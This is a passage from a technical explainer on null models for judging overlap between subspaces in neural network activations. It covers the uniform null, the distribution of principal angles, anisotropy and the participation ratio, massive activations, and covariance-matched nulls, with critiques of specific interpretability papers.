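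Orthonormalising also removes the size of each direction from the comparison. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares two measures of how strongly attention heads interact. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The older measure, the Composition Score, multiplies the heads' weight matrices without orthonormalising them, so the directions with the largest weights dominate. The newer measure, the projection kernel, is the sum of the squared cosines, or k times the overlap score. In the small language model GPT2-small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads. The correlations were only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which are the pairs a researcher would report. The Composition Score also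 involves additional weight matrices, so orthonormalisation is not the only difference between the measures.

### What each summary hides

Papers usually reduce the angles to one number. The three pairs of four-dimensional subspaces below have the same overlap score but very different angles.

| Cosines of the four angles | Smallest angle | Mean angle | Mean cosine | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
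| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0° | 67.5° | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 45° | 67.5° | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 60° | 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The smallest angle can show that one direction is shared, but it does not measure how well the others align. The mean angle does not distinguish one fully shared direction from two half-shared ones. It also compresses most of the interesting range into a few degrees. If all the angles are equal, 88° corresponds to an overlap of 0.001 and 80° to 0.03. The mean cosine is higher for many weak alignments than for one perfect alignment.

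The overlap score is the easiest to interpret, because k times the score acts as a count of shared dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues illustrate this with subspaces built from one set of perpendicular vectors, where the sum of squared cosines is exactly the number of those vectors that the subspaces share. However, the count is the same for one shared direction as for four directions at 60°, so it is best to report all the cosines when k is small.

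### The expected overlap of random subspaces

A researcher can draw a random k-dimensional subspace for the uniform null by generating k vectors of independent Gaussian numbers and taking their span. All directions are equally likely, so the overlap has the same distribution whether both subspaces are random or one is fixed.

The expected overlap follows from symmetry. A random unit vector has d squared coordinates that add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. Its projection onto a fixed m-dimensional subspace therefore has an expected squared length of m/d. The smaller subspace contains k perpendicular vectors of this kind, so the squared cosines add up to km/d on average. Dividing by k gives

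expected overlap score = m/d = max(k, m)/d

This result is exact in any number of dimensions. For Nadaf's four-dimensional persona subspaces in 5,120 dimensions, it gives the chance level of 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

The overlap between random subspaces also varies little. For two k-dimensional subspaces, the standard deviation of the score is close to √2(1 − k/d)/d. With k = 16 and d = 4,096, the mean is 0.0039 and the standard deviation is 0.00034. A score of 0.005 is therefore about three standard deviations above chance, even though the subspaces share less than a tenth of one dimension out of sixteen.

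### How widely the angles spread

The individual cosines vary much more than their average. Write x for a squared cosine, α for k/d and β for m/d. Aubrun derives the distribution of the angles when all the dimensions are large. If k + m is at most d, the squared cosines fill the interval between

x₋ and x₊ = α + β − 2αβ ∓ 2√(αβ(1 − α)(1 − β))

with density

f(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2παx(1 − x))

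For equal dimensions, the lower edge is zero and the upper edge simplifies to

x₊ = 4(k/d)(1 − k/d)

The square root of x₊ is the largest cosine to expect by chance. Equivalently, if sin²a = k/d and sin²b = m/d, the smallest principal angle is close to 90° − (a + b).

| Dimensions of the two subspaces | Mean overlap score | Largest cosine | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in 4,096 | 0.004 | 0.125 | 83° |
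| 100 in 4,096 | 0.024 | 0.31 | 72° |
| 64 in 768 | 0.083 | 0.55 | 56° |
| 100 in 768 | 0.130 | 0.67 | 48° |
| 384 in 768 | 0.500 | 1 | 0° |

In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.67 is normal between the best-aligned directions of two random 100-dimensional subspaces, though it would be extraordinary between two directions chosen in advance. Calculating principal angles means searching every direction in both subspaces for the best match, and larger subspaces offer more possible matches.

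In the last row, each subspace fills half of the space. Aubrun proves that in this case the angles are spread evenly from 0° to 90° in the limit. When each subspace fills more than half of the space, the two must share some dimensions. For example, two 400-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 400 + 400 − 768 = 32 dimensions.

### Exact distributions and p-values

The upper edge is a limit for large dimensions and not a significance threshold. For smaller subspaces, the joint density of the squared cosines x₁, …, x_k is known exactly. It is proportional to

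∏ xᵢ^((m−k−1)/2) (1 − xᵢ)^((d−m−k−1)/2) × ∏ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the last product runs over all pairs i < j and makes nearly equal cosines unlikely. Random matrix theorists call this distribution the Jacobi orthogonal ensemble. It is much older than its use for random subspaces: Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate Analysis and Jacobi Ensembles*, traces the density to five statisticians who derived it simultaneously in 1939.

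Calculating the distribution of the largest cosine from this density is difficult, so Johnstone provides an approximation. Define two angles by sin²(γ/2) = (k − ½)/(d − 1) and sin²(φ/2) = (m − ½)/(d − 1). The largest squared cosine is then approximately μ + σZ, where

μ = sin²((φ + γ)/2)

σ³ = sin⁴(φ + γ) / (4(d − 1)² sin φ sin γ)

and Z follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which has a median of −1.27 and a 95th percentile of 0.98. For k = m = 16 and d = 4,096, μ is 0.0151 and σ is 0.0015. The largest cosine has a median of 0.115 and exceeds 0.129 in 5% of random pairs. The limiting edge of 0.125 lies between the two, and roughly one random pair in eight exceeds it. The approximation works well even for small subspaces. Johnstone simulated a case equivalent to pairs of five-dimensional subspaces in 15 dimensions, using a closely related version of the formula, and 95.9% of the results fell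 below the nominal 95th percentile.

The largest angle also has an exact distribution, which Absil, Edelman and Koev published in 2006. Johnstone approximates it by replacing one subspace with its orthogonal complement, which turns each cosine into a sine and the largest angle into the smallest. Between random 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the largest angle is typically about 89.9°, and it falls below 89° less than once in a million draws. A largest angle of 80° would therefore be strong evidence that every direction in each subspace has some counterpart in the other. A largest angle near 90° doesn't show that the subspaces share no directions, because a single unshared direction is enough to produce it.

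Most researchers simulate the null instead. A thousand random pairs of subspaces take little time to generate, and the simulation works for any summary of the angles between them.

### Allowing for estimation noise

These formulas describe chance alignment between subspaces, but not how high the cosines should be when directions really are shared. Sampling error lowers those cosines, as the noise ceiling shows. Statisticians who combine several kinds of measurement on the same people have developed methods that handle both chance alignment and sampling error. The geometry is the same, except that each dimension corresponds to one person, because their datasets have people in common but not measurements.

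Prothero, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)*, model each dataset as a signal with few dimensions plus noise. To decide whether a candidate direction belongs to the signal, they first estimate how far noise may have turned the signal subspace. They call their procedure a rotational bootstrap:

1. Keep the estimated strengths of the signal directions, but give the signal a random orientation.
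2. Add noise that resembles the estimated noise.
3. Extract the subspace again and measure its largest angle to the signal subspace from step 1.
4. Repeat this 400 times and take a high percentile of the angles, such as the 95th.

Subtracting the estimated signal from the data leaves too little variance along the signal directions for the remainder to be used as noise in step 2. Prothero and colleagues therefore fill in the missing variance with draws from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

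The method then compares the candidate with chance using the random direction bound, a low percentile of the angles between uniformly random unit vectors and a fixed subspace of the same dimension as the estimated signal. The candidate is indistinguishable from an arbitrary direction if its angle to the estimated subspace, plus a margin for estimation error, exceeds this bound. Prothero and colleagues also discard weak signal directions until the bootstrap angle is at most about 0.38 times the random direction bound. If the ratio were above 0.5, the method could find a direction both compatible with the signal and indistinguishable from a random direction.

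The bound applies to one direction at a time, which matters when researchers use it to judge principal angles. Ackerman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces*, used it to test whether subspaces found in 375 people reappeared in a second group of 377, most of them relatives of the first. They treated any principal angle below the bound as an indication of reproducibility, and a majority of such angles as rigorous evidence. The rule for single angles is too lenient, because several principal angles between random subspaces can fall below the bound. For two random 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, a bound at the 5th percentile is about 85.4°, and about four of the sixteen principal angles are smaller than that. The majority rule is safer, because the proportion of angles below the bound approaches one half only when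 the random subspaces fill half of the space.

*A Spectral Method for Multi-View Subspace Learning Using the Product of Projections* (Sergazinov, Taeb and Gaynanova, 2024) uses all the principal angles at once. It multiplies the projection matrices AAᵀ and BBᵀ, and the non-zero singular values of the product are the cosines of the principal angles. Without noise, shared directions have a cosine of exactly 1, partially aligned directions have cosines between 0 and 1, and the rest have a cosine of 0. Noise spreads these values into clusters, and the shared cluster drops below 1. The method counts a direction as shared if its cosine exceeds two thresholds.

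The chance threshold is √x₊ from the uniform null, computed with the full estimated dimensions of both subspaces. This choice is cautious because it treats every estimated direction as potential noise. The other threshold marks how low the cosine of a shared direction could fall because of estimation error. Sergazinov and colleagues estimate it with a modified rotational bootstrap that preserves the observed alignment between the two subspaces. Rotating each dataset separately would make the artificial subspaces nearly orthogonal and underestimate the error.

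The chance threshold can be high in small datasets. In their simulations, the signal subspaces had nine and eight dimensions in a space of 50, which gives a threshold √x₊ of 0.75. Keeping too many directions raises the threshold further and can make the shared cluster hard to distinguish from noise, while keeping too few can remove a shared direction. Sergazinov and colleagues prefer to keep slightly too many, and advise reducing the number if the cosines form no visible clusters.

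Both methods assume independent noise of equal variance, so the bootstrap thresholds would need adjusting before anyone applied them to a language model.

### The uniform null in interpretability papers

Feucht and colleagues compared the subspaces they had trained on month, weekday, hour and addition tasks, each with 8 to 16 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional space. They averaged the cosines without squaring them, and their baseline was 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces. The chance level for this average is about 0.053, more than ten times the 0.004 expected for squared cosines, so a reader who confused the two measures would misjudge the result. Using 16 dimensions for every random pair makes little difference, because two random eight-dimensional subspaces would average about 0.04. The similarity between output subspaces rose well above the baseline around layers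 16 to 20, where patching also located the computation. But training started every basis inside the principal components that explain at least 90% of the variance, whereas the random subspaces could point anywhere.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) investigated why models choose wrong answers when their activations encode the right one. They trained one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose, then compared the subspaces spanned by the probes' weights. Random subspaces had a mean principal angle of about 88.7°, while the observed angle was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in the later ones. In 4,096 dimensions, three-dimensional random subspaces would give a mean of 88.7°, and four-dimensional ones would give 88.5°. Three is plausible for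 a question with four options, because a classifier's choice depends only on the differences between its four weight vectors.

The uniform null is useful in the later layers, where it shows that the two subspaces are barely closer than arbitrary ones. The signals in them may still be related, because principal angles depend only on the directions and not on how activations vary along them, so perpendicular directions can carry correlated information. Park and colleagues projected the activations onto each subspace and used centred kernel alignment to compare the projections. The similarity stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 0.2 or less for random subspaces.

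In the same study, Park and colleagues found that the subspace for the model's choice was 65° to 70° from the directions that directly set the probabilities of the answer symbols, at the layers where they intervened. If the angles between the two subspaces were equal, the overlap would be 0.12 to 0.18, over a hundred times the chance level. They still concluded that the subspaces are clearly separated and that their intervention does not mainly work by changing those probabilities directly. That conclusion concerns how much of one subspace lies outside the other, which a comparison with chance does not address.

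Yamagiwa and colleagues used random orthogonal subspaces as a reference for attention-head weights. Each head in GPT2-small reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional residual stream. The expected sum of squared cosines for a random pair is 64²/768 = 5.33, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The model has about 9,500 pairs of heads in which one head comes from an earlier layer than the other. Among that many random pairs, even the highest sum would typically be below 6.

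They also checked their measure on a known interaction in a two-layer model. Two heads in that model copy information from the previous token, and induction heads use that information to continue repeated sequences. The projection kernel was large only for the two pairs that matched a copying head with the strongest induction head. The Composition Score was large for just one of those pairs.

### What the uniform null can test

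The uniform null suits weights especially well. If a network's weights start as independent Gaussian numbers, the subspaces they span are uniformly random before training. Overlap above this null then means that training has aligned the heads more than their initialisation would. Weights are also known exactly, so there is no sampling error to correct for.

For any kind of subspace, the uniform null protects against mistaking the effect of a large k for sharing. In 768 dimensions, increasing k from 16 to 100 raises the chance overlap from 0.02 to 0.13, so a higher score at the larger k may reflect nothing else. One remedy is to rescale the score:

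(overlap score − m/d) / (1 − m/d)

The corrected score averages zero for random subspaces and equals 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. The correction lowers a score of 0.20 between 100-dimensional subspaces to 0.08.

For activations, rejecting the uniform null is only weak evidence of a shared concept, because anisotropy can align unrelated subspaces too.

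## How uneven activation variance inflates apparent sharing

Directions computed from activations point mostly where the activations vary, so two otherwise unrelated directions can line up. The size of the effect depends mainly on the participation ratio.

### The expected cosine of two unrelated directions

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns texts to two classes and takes the difference between the classes' mean activations. One class will happen to use common words slightly more often or have slightly longer sentences, and the difference will point partly along whichever of these properties moves the activations most. A second random labelling, on other texts, will tend to pick up the same properties. With n texts per class, each difference has mean zero and covariance 2Σ/n, where Σ is the activation covariance. The factor 2/n only changes the length, so each direction behaves like a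 random draw with covariance Σ.

Let x and y be two independent draws of this kind, written in coordinates along the principal directions, so that xᵢ and yᵢ both have variance λᵢ. Their dot product is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ. If we square it and average, the cross terms vanish and each coordinate contributes λᵢ². The average squared length of each vector is the sum of the λᵢ. A squared cosine is the squared dot product divided by both squared lengths, so

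expected squared cosine ≈ tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ)² = 1 / participation ratio

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. The approximation lies in dividing one average by another instead of averaging the ratio.

If all d eigenvalues are equal, the formula gives 1/d, the value under the uniform null. Otherwise, the uniform null understates the chance level by a factor of about d divided by the participation ratio. *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (Smith, Ortmann and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for large samples, that the variance of the cosine for data centred on zero is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the uniform null is the easiest null of this kind to reject.

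### An example with twenty strong directions

A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions might have twenty directions that each carry 4% of the variance, with the remaining 20% spread evenly over the other 4,076. The squared variance shares of the twenty add up to 20 × 0.04² = 0.032, and the rest add only 0.00001, so the participation ratio is 1/0.032, or about 31. Two unrelated directions therefore have an expected squared cosine of about 0.032. The uniform null gives 1/4,096, or 0.00024, which is too low by a factor of 131.

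Suppose a researcher finds a cosine of 0.17 between two concepts in this space. Under the uniform null, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√4,096 = 0.0156, so 0.17 is about eleven standard deviations from zero. With the correct covariance, the standard deviation is about 0.18, and roughly a third of unrelated pairs have a cosine at least that far from zero.

Some papers from 2026 still judge cosines against the baseline for uniformly random directions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the variance of 1/d and uses it as the baseline for comparing text embeddings. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that a cosine above 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero. In the twenty-direction space, more than three quarters of unrelated pairs would have a cosine above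 0.05 in absolute value.

The cosines in the steering paper are much larger than 0.05. In Gemma-3 12B, three of four steering vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. The fourth was not aligned with them, so anisotropy does not push every vector in that model in the same direction. But in Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 even though steering with them had no effect on behaviour. The paper concludes that moderate alignment does not predict whether steering works.

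### From directions to subspaces

The same reasoning applies to subspaces. If two k-dimensional subspaces have random orientations within the same r dimensions, their expected overlap score is k/r, however large the surrounding space is. Real activations have no sharp boundary at r, so the participation ratio serves as a rough substitute. In the twenty-direction example, the expected overlaps are:

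| Dimensions (k) | Uniform null (k/d) | k / participation ratio | Spans of k draws with covariance Σ | Subspaces inside the twenty directions (k/20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

The last two columns differ in how the subspaces are obtained. Random draws include some of the weak directions. PCA on a large sample picks out the strong ones, so two sets of sixteen principal components would overlap at 0.80 even if they came from texts on unrelated subjects. For random draws, the formula k/r works well while k is small, but becomes too high as the subspaces use up the strong directions.

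### When the approximation weakens

For normally distributed draws, 1/participation ratio never underestimates the true value, and in the example it is nearly exact (0.032 against a true value of 0.031). It overestimates more when one direction dominates. If a single direction held 59% of the variance and the rest were spread evenly, the participation ratio would be 2.9 and the formula would give 0.35, but the true value would be 0.16. If the single direction held 97%, the formula would give 0.94 instead of 0.65. These values are all hundreds or thousands of times 1/d, so the conclusion about the uniform null still holds, but a researcher should not use the formula as the chance level when one direction dominates.

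Researchers must also estimate the participation ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* distinguishes its true value from the value usually computed from a sample covariance. For normally distributed activations, using n independent samples adds about 1/n to the estimate of the squared cosine expected by chance. With 100 samples, the example's participation ratio would appear to be 24 instead of 31. This overestimate of chance similarity tends to hide real sharing rather than create false sharing.

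A more basic limit is that real concept directions are not random draws, and some avoid the high-variance directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found that, in 18 models, the direction that raises the probability of the token a model is about to predict is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance. For such a direction, 1/participation ratio would be too high a baseline.

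### A common mean

The earliest reports of anisotropy in language models concerned the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words. According to *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), Ethayarajh found in 2019 that this average approached 1 in BERT and GPT-2, and described the representations as lying in a narrow cone. In 2022, Rudman and colleagues objected that this average does not measure unequal variance. It approaches 1 whenever the mean of the data is far from zero and equals 0 for centred data of any shape.

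A common mean and unequal variance affect different comparisons. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* measured cosines in UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. In the middle layers, two random activations had a cosine of about 0.75 if both came from text or both from images, and 0.65 if one came from each. If activations have similar lengths, a cosine of 0.75 means a common vector accounts for about three quarters of their average squared length. PCA without centring would return something close to that vector as the first component of any dataset from the same modality.

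Subtracting one activation from another removes the common vector. The steering vectors in the study are averages of such differences, so the cosine of 0.75 does not apply to them, although contrasts can reintroduce a shared mean in other ways. Subtraction does not remove unequal variance, and the study's random baseline of ±0.03 does not account for it. Still, the results are hard to explain by anisotropy alone, because text and image vectors had cosines of 0.14 to 0.60 for five concepts but about zero for size, depth and left–right position. Steering also provided causal evidence. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors achieved 84% of the steering effect that image vectors had on images, and image vectors achieved 74% of the effect that text vectors had on text.

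For the same reason, the participation ratio should come from centred data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres its text embeddings before computing the ratio, because the mean direction would otherwise dominate the spectrum.

### A few coordinates with massive activations

Massive activations are a separate source of anisotropy. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first identifying extreme coordinates in GPT-2. Their 2021 paper called these coordinates rogue dimensions and warned that they distort cosine similarity. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), a few coordinates reach 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical magnitude. Each time, they are coordinates 138, 378 and 447 in GPT-2, and 788, 1384 and 4062 in a Llama model.

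Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise. They counted each layer's attention and feed-forward parts as separate blocks. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks adds extreme values to a few tokens. The residual stream carries these values almost unchanged through the middle of the network, where other blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Block 62 then cancels the extreme values by adding nearly opposite ones. An analysis of the middle layers is therefore much more exposed to them than an analysis of the first or last layers.

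Sun and colleagues also found that the extreme coordinates rise together in almost fixed ratios. They therefore form one direction with several large entries, and a single principal component can capture nearly all of their variance.

This direction need not reflect the meaning of the text. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate triggers massive activations in each of six models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894 of the input to an early feed-forward block. When they generated random inputs for that block and moved the largest value into coordinate 894, the output showed massive activations, but moving the value into other coordinates did not have this effect.

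### Word frequency and token position

Some of the unevenness comes from the training data. In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) attribute anisotropy to training that weights tokens by how often they occur. Frequency may not be the whole explanation, since Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argued that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention.

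The participation ratio can depend as much on which tokens a researcher samples as on which model they study. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports participation ratios for several current open models. The first three columns below describe activations at tokens of ordinary text, before and after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The last two come from a separate set of 240 texts per model, at the last token of the user's request and at a formatting token just before the reply.

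| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | Participation ratio | After rescaling | Last token of request | Token before reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 43 | 94 | 63 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 | 97 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 | 42 | 8.6 |

When one coordinate holds 59% of the variance, the participation ratio can be as high as 2.9, but the measured value in Qwen was 1.0. Other coordinates probably rise with it, as Sun and colleagues describe, so that one direction holds almost all the variance. In the 240-text sample, the same model had a ratio of 42 at the last token of the request. Because the ratio can vary this much within one model, it has to be measured at the same layer and token positions as the directions being compared.

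The token before the reply has a low ratio for a different reason. Reblitz-Richardson found no dominant coordinate there in OLMo or Llama, only activations with few effective dimensions. At a ratio of 10.2, unrelated directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream would have an expected squared cosine of almost 0.1, about 400 times the uniform value. The uniform null would therefore still be far off at this token even after the massive activations were removed.

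Llama's participation ratio of 1.5 seems to conflict with *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which found that dimensionality collapses abruptly in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia but not in Llama. The choice of tokens may explain the discrepancy, since Llama's dominant component largely disappeared when Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text.

Inflation can also be mild. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for cases where one layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream, and counts a cosine of −0.1 or lower between the two layers' additions as a reversal. In a Llama model, these additions clustered in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions, so the study measured chance by comparing the additions of adjacent layers on different tokens. Those cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for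 uniformly random directions. By this measure, the cutoff is about three standard deviations from chance, rather than the six under the uniform null.

Anisotropy also occurs in image models, and it can persist despite training against it. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) examined image models trained with a penalty that pushes their 64-dimensional outputs towards equal variance in every direction. The participation ratio still stayed low throughout training.

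### Alignment in an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any alignment between its directions cannot come from learning. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 speech sounds, then ran PCA separately on the two sets of averages to find speaker directions and sound directions. In an untrained version of the speech model CPC-big, whose activations were highly anisotropic, the first two speaker directions were strongly aligned with the first two sound directions. In the trained version, the two sets were nearly orthogonal.

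Under a uniform null, the untrained network would have appeared to share directions between speakers and sounds. Some of this alignment may come from the audio itself, because standard audio features, which are computed without a network, also had aligned pairs. But anisotropy does not force directions to align. Mohamed and colleagues scored the evenness of variance from 0 to 1, and no layer of any model they tested scored above 0.18, yet the trained models represented speakers and sounds in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Low overlap is surprising when activations are this uneven, but under a uniform null it would look unremarkable.

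### Why "times chance" grows with model width

Papers often report overlap as a multiple of the uniform chance level. For two k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, this multiple is the overlap score times d/k, so it grows in proportion to d even if the overlap does not change. Nadaf's persona overlap of 0.513 is 657 times chance in 5,120 dimensions, but would be only 164 times chance in a model with 1,280 dimensions.

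The multiple for unrelated directions grows in the same way. Suppose that a wider model still has twenty directions with 4% of the variance each, and spreads the remaining 20% over more dimensions:

| Width (d) | Participation ratio | Expected squared cosine | Multiple of the uniform null | Cosine of 0.17, in uniform standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 31 | 0.032 | 33 | 5 |
| 4,096 | 31 | 0.032 | 131 | 11 |
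| 16,384 | 31 | 0.032 | 524 | 22 |

The strong directions have the same geometry in every row, yet the evidence against the uniform null appears to become overwhelming as width increases. Comparing these multiples between small and large models could therefore make sharing appear to increase with scale when only the width has changed.

Some evidence suggests that real models behave like this. In models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda separated the directions most closely tied to the next token from the rest of the residual stream. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the prediction-related part had fewer than 20 effective dimensions at every width, while the remainder grew with the model. This does not establish that the full set of activations keeps a fixed effective dimension. More varied prompts change the number, and Guda's procedure limits each of the two subspaces it extracts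 around the prediction direction to twelve dimensions, which helps keep the total small.

### Correct and incorrect answers after post-training

Jha and colleagues apply the uniform null to the most anisotropic part of a model. They wanted to know what the coordinates with unusually large average activations do, and how post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a better reasoner) changes them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they selected every coordinate whose average activation was unusually far from zero for its layer, which was about 5% of the coordinates, or roughly 70 of 1,536.

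They then had the model produce correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problems, and extracted one subspace from the activations for each kind of solution. They measured overlap as the square root of the overlap score used here, so the two measures agree at 0 and 1. The overlap was close to 1.0 in the selected coordinates and lower in the others. In an appendix, they derive the overlap expected under the uniform null. It is near zero when the surrounding space is large, so they conclude that the observed overlap reflects "mathematically profound shared structure".

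The derivation is correct, but the comparison supports only the weakest claim of sharing, that the two subspaces are not arbitrary. The selected group has only about 70 dimensions, which raises the chance level. The paper does not give the dimensions of the subspaces. If each had 20, random subspaces within the group would have an overlap measure of √(20/70), or 0.53. If each had 70, the measure would be 1 whatever the activations were. For subspaces of equal dimension, the expected squared overlap is about 20 times higher in the selected group than in the much larger remainder, so group size may explain part of the difference between the groups.

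The selection rule also makes a high overlap likely. It selects coordinates with large average activation, and correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, written by the same model, will share most of that average. Unless the researchers centred the activations, which the paper does not specify, the leading direction of both subspaces would be close to the shared mean. Massive activations could still produce a high overlap after centring. The uniform null cannot separate these explanations from sharing specific to reasoning. Drawing null directions from the activation covariance would be a first step towards separating them.

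Jha and colleagues, however, argue that these coordinates support coherent text in general, whether or not the reasoning is right, and that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mostly through the other coordinates. They would therefore expect an overlap caused by anisotropy. Their interventions provide better evidence. Setting the selected coordinates to zero raised the pretrained model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) to 3.9 million from 8.8, while zeroing the same number of other coordinates raised it to 31. Restoring the length of the activation vectors afterwards made little difference.

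Jha and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model by adjusting only one multiplier per coordinate. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 64.5% to 70.0% when all the multipliers could change, to 69.4% when those for the selected coordinates stayed fixed, and to 65.1% when only those could change. Training an equally small set of other coordinates raised accuracy to 67.5%, so the number of multipliers does not explain the whole difference. Jha and colleagues caution that these experiments do not prove that the selected coordinates and the rest have entirely separate roles, partly because removing equal numbers of coordinates does not remove equal amounts of activation.

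The overlap also cannot show that the selected coordinates barely distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning, as they further claim. Two groups of activations can span the same subspace but occupy different parts of it, in which case a linear probe could tell them apart. A probe restricted to the selected coordinates would test the claim directly. The overlap between the subspaces is best compared with the noise ceiling, which here is the overlap between two separate samples of correct solutions. If that is also close to 1.0, correctness makes little difference to the subspace, as their argument requires.

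## Drawing null subspaces from the activation covariance

A covariance-matched null draws random directions with the same covariance as the real activations. These draws mostly favor the directions in which the activations vary most. Directions for unrelated concepts tend to do the same, so anisotropy alone should not push an overlap above this null. Neuroscientists have used the method since 2016 to compare patterns of brain activity. It needs more care in language models, where massive activations can leave the test unable to detect any shared directions.

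### The procedure

Kimmel and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, give the procedure for single directions. A researcher can extend it to subspaces of k and m dimensions as follows:

1. Collect n activations at the layer and token positions under study, subtract their mean and compute the covariance Σ. Write it as Σ = USUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix S contains their variances.
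2. Draw k vectors z of d independent Gaussian numbers, and compute x = U√S z for each. The factor √S stretches the draw along the high-variance directions, so x has covariance Σ.
3. Orthonormalise the k vectors to obtain a random subspace, and use m new draws for the other one.
4. Compute the overlap score between the two. Repeat thousands of times and compare the observed score with the results.

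With 4,096 coordinates, Σ has almost 17 million entries, but we don't need to build it. If we multiply each of the n centred activations by its own random Gaussian number and add the results, the sum has covariance Σ up to a constant factor, which disappears in step 3.

Step 3 draws both subspaces at random. Some researchers keep one real subspace fixed and randomise only the other. This doesn't change the null distribution when the draws are uniform, but it does when they come from the activation covariance, because a fixed subspace that contains high-variance directions will overlap more with the random draws than one that avoids them.

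Kimmel and colleagues advise against reducing the data to the top principal components before this test. The random directions would then come from a much smaller space than the real ones could occupy, and the p-values would be too large. The null that Luo and colleagues drew inside the eight directions of largest variance has this limitation and also weights all eight equally. Its cosines with the real direction had a standard deviation of 0.338, close to the value of 1/√8 = 0.354 for a direction that lies entirely inside those eight dimensions.

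### Preparation and movement in the motor cortex

The method comes from *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016). In each trial, a monkey saw one of eight targets, waited for a signal and then reached for the target. The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other, and compared 300 milliseconds of activity during preparation with 300 milliseconds around the start of the movement. Most neurons were active in both periods, and existing models assumed that the two patterns of activity occupied overlapping subspaces.

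Elsayed and colleagues ran PCA separately on each period and kept ten components from each. They then calculated an alignment index, which Gontier and colleagues later used in a symmetrical form:

A = tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₀)

The columns of D are the ten movement components, C is the covariance of the preparatory activity, and σ₁ to σ₁₀ are the ten largest eigenvalues of C. The numerator is the preparatory variance that the movement components capture. The denominator is the most that any ten directions could capture, so the index runs from 0 to 1. Unlike the overlap score, the index gives more weight to directions with more variance. The two measures are equal if the preparatory activity varies equally in ten dimensions and not at all in the rest. Kimmel and colleagues also use the name "alignment index" for an unweighted version, which is identical to the overlap score.

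The index was close to zero in both monkeys. To test whether this was lower than chance, Elsayed and colleagues estimated Σ from all the times in the task and drew 10,000 random samples of subspaces. The observed index was below this null in both monkeys (p < 0.001). They concluded that the two periods appear to be "actively misaligned". Four simulated models of the motor cortex all had significantly higher indices than the real data, so the finding was also evidence against the models.

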